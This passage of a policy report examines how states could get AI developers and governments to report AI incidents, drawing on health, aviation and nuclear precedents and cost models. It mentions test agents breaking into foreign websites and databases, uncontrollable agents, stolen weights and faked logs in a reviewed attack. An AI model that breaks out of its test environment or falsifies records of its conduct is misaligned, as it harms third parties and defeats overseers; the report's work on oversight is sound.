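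China has not signed the September call or the Paris Declaration, but that does not mean it rejects incident reporting. In July 2025 it proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and the action plan it published at the time called for countries to share information about AI safety threats. It may object less to the idea than to joining a scheme that Western governments designed. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, argued at a forum on China in September that countries with different rules could still agree on incident reporting. However, the trend is not encouraging. In July the think tank Brookings published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

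G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). They look unlikely to make a commitment on incident reports, since the United States is the host and the ministers left the subject out. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the agenda and that sources saw the summit as a setting for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Even a strong statement would not be binding, because the G20 cannot compel its members.

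### Should willing states start alone?

The case for starting with a few states is that nobody has run such a system. A dozen governments could learn within a year how many reports arrive, which categories confuse people and whether the night-time telephone numbers work. A small group could also share secrets more easily than 170 countries could.

A small group could learn more than one would expect from its membership. Australia and Germany, whose websites OpenAI's agents entered, signed the September call and could have reported what they saw. Britain's institute tests American models and found one of the year's incidents. The European Commission, another signatory, already receives compulsory reports from American developers, although it would need permission to pass the details on. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Paris Declaration and could report to the group voluntarily.

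The objection to this arrangement is its limited coverage. American companies built the models in all the known agent break-ins of 2026, so if the group had relied on reports from developers' home states, it would not have heard from the US government about any of them. Chinese developers would report nothing, though some now rival the leading American ones and their models are used worldwide. Google and Meta have not promised to report. Under a voluntary scheme, companies would also report mostly the events they were content to admit, and ministers might take a year with few reports as evidence of safety. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China for global safeguards to work.

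The objection is strongest for stolen weights, because only the developer, which is probably American or Chinese, is likely to know of a theft. When agents break into foreign systems, the victims' governments can report some of the information that the developer's government withholds. A small scheme would therefore be worth starting for agent incidents, but governments could not rely on it to learn of thefts.

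The American objection also concerns new oversight bodies, so it need not rule out a list of telephone numbers and a common form, which involve no oversight. American officials have discussed coordinated responses to security threats with allies. The willing states could publish their form and let any government use it without joining. The nuclear convention similarly lets states report accidents that the compulsory rule does not cover.

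In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They did not need to trust each other's intentions because both feared a misunderstanding. The United States and China could make a similar agreement covering agents that their operators cannot stop and stolen models that may be running on the other's territory. They would have less reason to honor it for stolen models, which a government might prefer to keep, than for uncontrolled agents, which are useful to neither country.

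## Ways to make reporting more likely

Even if every state had a telephone number and a form for reporting incidents, officials and company lawyers could still decide not to use them. Each proposed remedy addresses a particular reason for not reporting, and some remedies conflict with each other. The recent reform of the International Health Regulations shows what governments will accept, because they considered many of the same remedies and adopted few in full.

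### What states accepted in the health reforms

After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the regulations. WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) records which governments proposed which changes. With the talks close to collapse, governments adopted a much shorter package on 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's World Health Assembly (Phelan and Gostin, *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, 2025).

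| Proposal | Proposed by | What states adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that give focal points the authority and resources to do their job | Russia; Malaysia, as an option | A "National IHR Authority" to coordinate the rules; states adjust their laws "as appropriate" |
| 48 hours to assess an event, counted from when the focal point hears of it | India, New Zealand, the United States and others | No such limit in the article on notification |
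| WHO must tell other states if a country does not accept help within 48 hours | United States | WHO "should" tell them, where the old text had "may"; no deadline |
| An alert below the level of an emergency | India, Malaysia, South Korea, the United States and others | Nothing below an emergency; a new level above it |

The new level, the "pandemic emergency", is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely, is overwhelming health systems and is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action. States rejected an "early action alert" for lesser events on which WHO wanted to issue recommendations.

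A milder alert might have reassured focal points who worry that a report will lead to a declared emergency. But it could also have brought travel bans on a country whose outbreak WHO would otherwise have handled in confidence. An alarm reserved for catastrophes does governments little harm in ordinary years. An AI scheme should therefore send its lower-level alerts privately between governments, because governments would probably resist public ones too.

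The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had not objected in time. An ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so this opt-out rule brings in far more countries. Eleven states refused: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven were waiting for their parliaments to approve the text. Germany had dropped its refusal by the time WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* counted 184 of 197 states as bound. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were on a slower timetable that ended in September 2026.

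The American refusal is the most discouraging for an AI rule. The United States had proposed some of the toughest changes in 2022, but after a change of government, its secretaries of health and state rejected the milder amendments that resulted. In *United States Rejection of 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, Kennedy and Rubio (2025) presented the rejection as keeping a promise "to fight for Americans in the international system". The United States still has to notify outbreaks under the earlier text, even though President Trump has ordered its withdrawal from WHO.

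### Power to report without clearance

Four in ten focal points named a lack of authority as a cause of delay. A law could let them notify WHO as soon as they judge that an event meets the criteria, and inform other ministries at the same time instead of asking them first.

The 2024 text does not go this far. It requires each state to have a National IHR Authority, and lets the state choose whether to combine it with the focal point. A senior office of this kind could overrule a reluctant trade ministry, but it could also become another office whose approval the focal point has to wait for.

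Wilson and colleagues suggest gentler measures, such as written agreements between ministries, alongside laws that give focal points more power. The effect of each measure on delays is still largely unknown, and they want WHO to collect evidence on how well each one works. They also found that half of the 105 states they surveyed had no plan for ongoing training of focal-point staff. An official who is unsure of the rule will ask for clearance even if the law does not require it.

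Governments have started to compare experience through a new committee, which first met in Geneva on 31 August 2026 and is supposed to help countries carry out the regulations. Its draft terms include legal instruments "empowering responsible authorities" and rely on "peer-learning", according to Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) of the Third World Network, an advocacy group. They object that the draft gives governments too little control over WHO's staff.

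An AI rule would need to allow reporting without prior approval at two levels. Each frontier developer could appoint a safety officer who may notify the national authority without a signature from lawyers or executives, and the national office could be equally free to notify other states. Both the officer and the office's staff would depend on an employer who may prefer silence. Protection against dismissal would help, as would a log of when the officer learned of an event and who asked for a delay. Intelligence services could still take a case away from the office by classifying it, so the law should require the office to send a bare warning even when the details are secret.

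### Acting on reports from outsiders

WHO can ask a government about a press report, which helps both when officials have missed an outbreak and when they have kept quiet about one. The American proposals of 2022 would have made this power much stronger by giving WHO 24 hours to offer its help. If the state had not accepted after another 48 hours and the danger was large enough, WHO would have had to share what it knew with other states immediately. In the Irkutsk plague case, WHO learned of the death on 2 October 2026, so the state's deadline to accept would have fallen on 5 October, five days before WHO's public notice.

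The United States also wanted to remove the requirement that WHO seek verification before acting. States chose to keep this requirement, and they had a good argument, since a false rumour can lead countries to close their borders as quickly as a true one.

AI incidents leave fewer traces that outsiders can find, but journalists have uncovered some incidents, as in the German website case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting AI incident reports from the public. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how intelligence agencies, investigative journalists and media auditors would pass on what they find.

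When a model is stolen, the only unofficial source may be an employee. Suppose an engineer tells an international office that a model has leaked. The office asks the national authority, which asks the company, and the company can guess who talked because only twelve people knew. By then, a legal ban on retaliation could not protect the engineer's anonymity. The office could instead ask every developer of similar models to check its records for the same week, so that the question does not point to one source. Rivals could abuse this channel by planting rumours, but the harm would be limited to a few searches of company logs.

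The office could tell participating states which questions had gone unanswered, though it could not force anyone to answer. A government that expects other states to be told has less to gain from ignoring the questions.

### Limits on retaliation

States would have less reason to fear travel and trade bans if other states promised not to impose them without scientific grounds. But Article 43 of the International Health Regulations lets states go beyond WHO's advice, and the 2024 amendment to that article added only a role for the Director-General in helping the states concerned settle their differences. Phelan and Gostin list the unclear rules on travel restrictions among the remaining gaps, because such restrictions can delay reporting.

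The evidence that retaliation affects reporting, such as the meningitis data, is stronger than the evidence that a treaty can prevent retaliation. Since sanctions on countries suspected of hiding an outbreak can encourage disclosure, a useful rule would be more lenient towards a state that reported an incident than towards one whose neighbours had to discover it.

The equivalent measures in AI would be a ban on a company's models, a cancelled government contract or public blame for the company's home country. Governments could agree that any restriction must address the reported danger and end when the company has fixed it. A hospital could still disconnect an AI agent with an unfixed flaw, but a ministry could not use the report as an excuse to favour a domestic supplier.

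Such a promise would be hard to enforce, since a ministry can always find another reason for a ban. It would also not bind customers and investors, whose reaction developers probably fear most. It is worth including because it is easy to add, but it is unlikely to persuade a reluctant company by itself.

### Confidential reports

Keeping reports confidential can protect a company from investors' reactions, which no promise between governments can do. It also addresses a common worry among focal points.

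Besides embarrassment, states worry about who will see the information they report. Malaysia proposed in the health talks that WHO should keep notified information away from anyone involved in "conflict and violence", but the adopted text contains no such rule. This worry would be stronger for AI, because a description of what a stolen model can do is useful to an army.

The leading companies have shown that they will share some secrets with each other. Their agreement through the Frontier Model Forum covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities of concern, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. These categories largely overlap with the triggers for stolen weights, agents and capability jumps. But the institute says it is unclear exactly how companies use the agreement.

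The main defect of confidentiality is that outsiders cannot tell a scheme that works from one that nobody uses. California's legislators already have this problem with SB 53. The office that receives reports could publish how many arrived, from which countries, and how long each took, while leaving out the names. Once an event is public, the office could also confirm the facts when people need a reliable account, as WHO may do under its own rules. Confidentiality should never delay notifying victims.

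A single leak could lead those who report incidents to stop. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government needs resources to protect and analyse reports as well as collect them. A small office that receives descriptions of stolen models will be a target for spies as soon as it opens.

### Should a company that reports escape punishment?

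Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, investigators study accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. Several countries have extended this approach to mistakes that caused no accident. American pilots can report such mistakes to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who report their own mistakes, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900.

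GovAI wants regulators to try a similar "safe harbor" for AI companies that report early and candidly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

The argument for protection is that it would make reports more candid as well as more numerous. A company that expects a prosecutor to read its report will have lawyers write it, which will slow it down and remove the speculation. But other governments need early guesses. If regulators punished errors like those in Anthropic's July account, companies would wait until they were certain before reporting.

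However, pilots can die in their own crashes, while the harm from a company's careless AI test falls mostly on strangers. Managers decide how much to spend on isolating a test environment, and they will spend less if the company can avoid the consequences by reporting an incident promptly. Regulators also should not give away victims' claims to compensation.

The two aims conflict, as a simple example shows. Suppose the fine for the carelessness that led to a theft is $100 million, and a company that stays silent has a 20% chance of exposure. Silence costs it $20 million on average, and reporting costs it $100 million. To make the two costs equal, the regulator needs an extra fine of $400 million for concealment, since 20% of $500 million is $100 million. If the regulator halves the original fine for companies that report, the extra fine can fall to $150 million, but an honest company then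 expects to pay half as much for carelessness.

Full protection suits individual employees, because they seldom control the safety budget and are often the only people who know what happened. For companies, a reduced fine seems better than no fine, but the reduction should not apply to deliberate or repeated failures or to victims' claims. The regulator could also agree not to use the report as evidence, as long as it can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere. This arrangement would not satisfy a company that faces lawsuits in several countries, because a safe harbour in one country does not bind courts in another. That problem is larger for an international AI rule than for a national one, because the notifications are meant to cross borders.

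### Penalties for silence, and audits

Penalties address two reasons for not reporting, the low chance of exposure and the small loss that follows it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and regulator-approved auditors to help detect it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. The drug industry's record suggests that legal deadlines work most of the time.

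States have refused to accept penalties for themselves. The United States and the European Union wanted a committee that could press governments to comply with the health regulations. They got one that Phelan and Gostin describe as facilitative and non-punitive, following a model African states had proposed. An AI agreement would probably not penalize states either, so any fines would have to come from national laws on companies. In the United States, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting with independent audits, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

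An auditor who reads a small random sample of test runs can easily miss rare incidents. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. An auditor who read a random 3% of those runs would have had a 17% chance of seeing at least one break-in (1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 0.17), and a 90% chance would have required reading about a third of them. Auditors should therefore concentrate on runs that might have reached the internet, as Anthropic's own search did. They would also need records that the company has not edited, and some independence from the company, which pays them.

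Penalties can backfire as well, because without required searches of agents' records a heavier fine gives companies another reason not to look.

### Independent investigation

GovAI recommends an independent investigation of every sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Investigations encourage reporting because other companies are less likely to hide similar events if they expect an outsider to reconstruct them, and because staff who cannot tell whether an event matters can learn from published findings. GovAI also recommends that developers write plans for fixing the failure, that regulators check whether developers follow them, and that the whole industry receive the lessons. European law does not require external investigations or routine sharing of lessons.

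METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far. The reviewers uncovered the faked logs, but because OpenAI limited their work, they could not establish what the company had understood in May. An investigator with legal powers could have asked for the messages from that month.

Investigations are also a burden on companies, so if only those that report are investigated, staying silent becomes more attractive. The duty to investigate should therefore depend on the event, not on how the authority learned of it, and a company that reported first could get a lighter process, such as more time to produce documents.

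Foreign investigations would be hard to staff because few experts can rerun a frontier model and interpret its behaviour, and many of them work for the companies or need their permission. Governments would also object to foreign investigators working inside their leading AI companies. WHO can only offer to help a country assess an outbreak, and the country may decline. For AI, the home country's own investigators would have to do the work and send other states a summary of the findings. This would be adequate between allies, but the American and Chinese governments would not believe each other's summaries if they suspected the company involved of covering something up.

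### Benefits for those who report

Offering countries benefits for reporting is the remedy with the best evidence. African countries reported more meningitis once a report could bring them subsidised vaccine. Governments have since tried to write the same exchange into international law on a much larger scale.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but they left its central bargain for an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiators have disagreed about the terms since July 2025, and the agreement cannot operate without them. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics, with three votes against, that called for the talks to conclude (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes,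 UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). After the ninth round of talks, governments again promised to finish the annex, this time for WHO's assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

Negotiators disagree about whether data sharing or benefits should come first. African states proposed in 2022 that nobody should have to share genetic data until a working system of benefits existed. They now favour a "federated model" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*), in which samples and data would stay with the country or region and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. Some negotiators reply that manufacturers may obtain the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate answered that countries will share confidently "when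 they can see what comes back".

Developing countries asked for a new fund in the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, but got only a "coordinating financial mechanism", which is supposed to steer existing money and attract more. Governments evidently accept that countries that report should get help, but they find it very hard to agree on how much to pay.

There is less to offer in return for reporting an AI incident than for reporting an outbreak, especially if the incident is a theft. After a break-in by an AI agent, a developer might gain from talking to other developers that have seen the same flaw. A state whose hospitals are under attack would benefit most from experts who can trace the agent to its developer, and perhaps from early use of a strong model to find weaknesses in its own systems, which would be the closest equivalent of a vaccine.

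Access to shared findings could reward companies for reporting, but limiting it to contributors would leave a company or country that has had no incidents exposed to the next one. Sharing the findings with everyone would remove the incentive, because companies that don't report would receive them too. A compromise would send a basic warning to everybody at risk and give the technical details first to companies that have completed the required search of their records, whether or not they found anything. Any developer can do this search, so early access would not depend on having had an incident.

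### One company's decision, before and after two remedies

Suppose a developer finds that its agents broke into a foreign company's database in six test runs, and the company has not noticed. A rule requires the developer to report the break-ins, and the maximum fine for not reporting is $1 million, as in California. The figures are invented and given in millions of dollars.

| Cost to the developer | If it reports | If it hides the event and is exposed |
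|---|---|---|
| Lost business | 60 | 240 |
| Lawsuits | 40 | 100 |
| Staff time and repairs | 10 | 10 |
| Fine for not reporting | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 110 | 351 |

The developer thinks the victim has a 10% chance of discovering the break-in. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore 10% of $351 million, or about $35 million, while reporting would cost $110 million, so the developer doesn't report.

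Suppose regulators keep reports confidential, but one report in three leaks. The expected loss of business from reporting falls from $60 million to $20 million. This lowers the total expected cost of reporting to $70 million, which is still twice the cost of not reporting.

Suppose instead that the government requires an audit of a random 3% of runs and raises the fine to $50 million. The audit has a 17% chance of finding at least one of the six runs. Combined with the 10% chance of exposure through the victim, the total chance of exposure is about 25%, since 1 − 0.90 × 0.83 ≈ 0.25. A hidden event would cost the developer $400 million if it came out, so silence now costs $100 million on average. Reporting in public costs $110 million, so the developer still does not report.

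| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 110 | 35 | Silence |
| Confidential reports | 70 | 35 | Silence |
| Audits and a larger fine | 110 | 100 | Silence |
| Both | 70 | 100 | Report |

With both remedies, reporting saves the developer $30 million, and it remains cheaper unless more than five in six reports become public. The result depends more on who makes the decision than on leaks, because an executive faces the embarrassment of a report this week but may have left by the time an unreported incident is exposed.

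The audit accounts for most of the second remedy's effect. With confidential reports and a 25% chance of exposure, the developer would report even without a fine, because staying silent would still cost it about $88 million. Without the audit, the chance of exposure would be 10%, and the fine would have to exceed $350 million to make the developer report.
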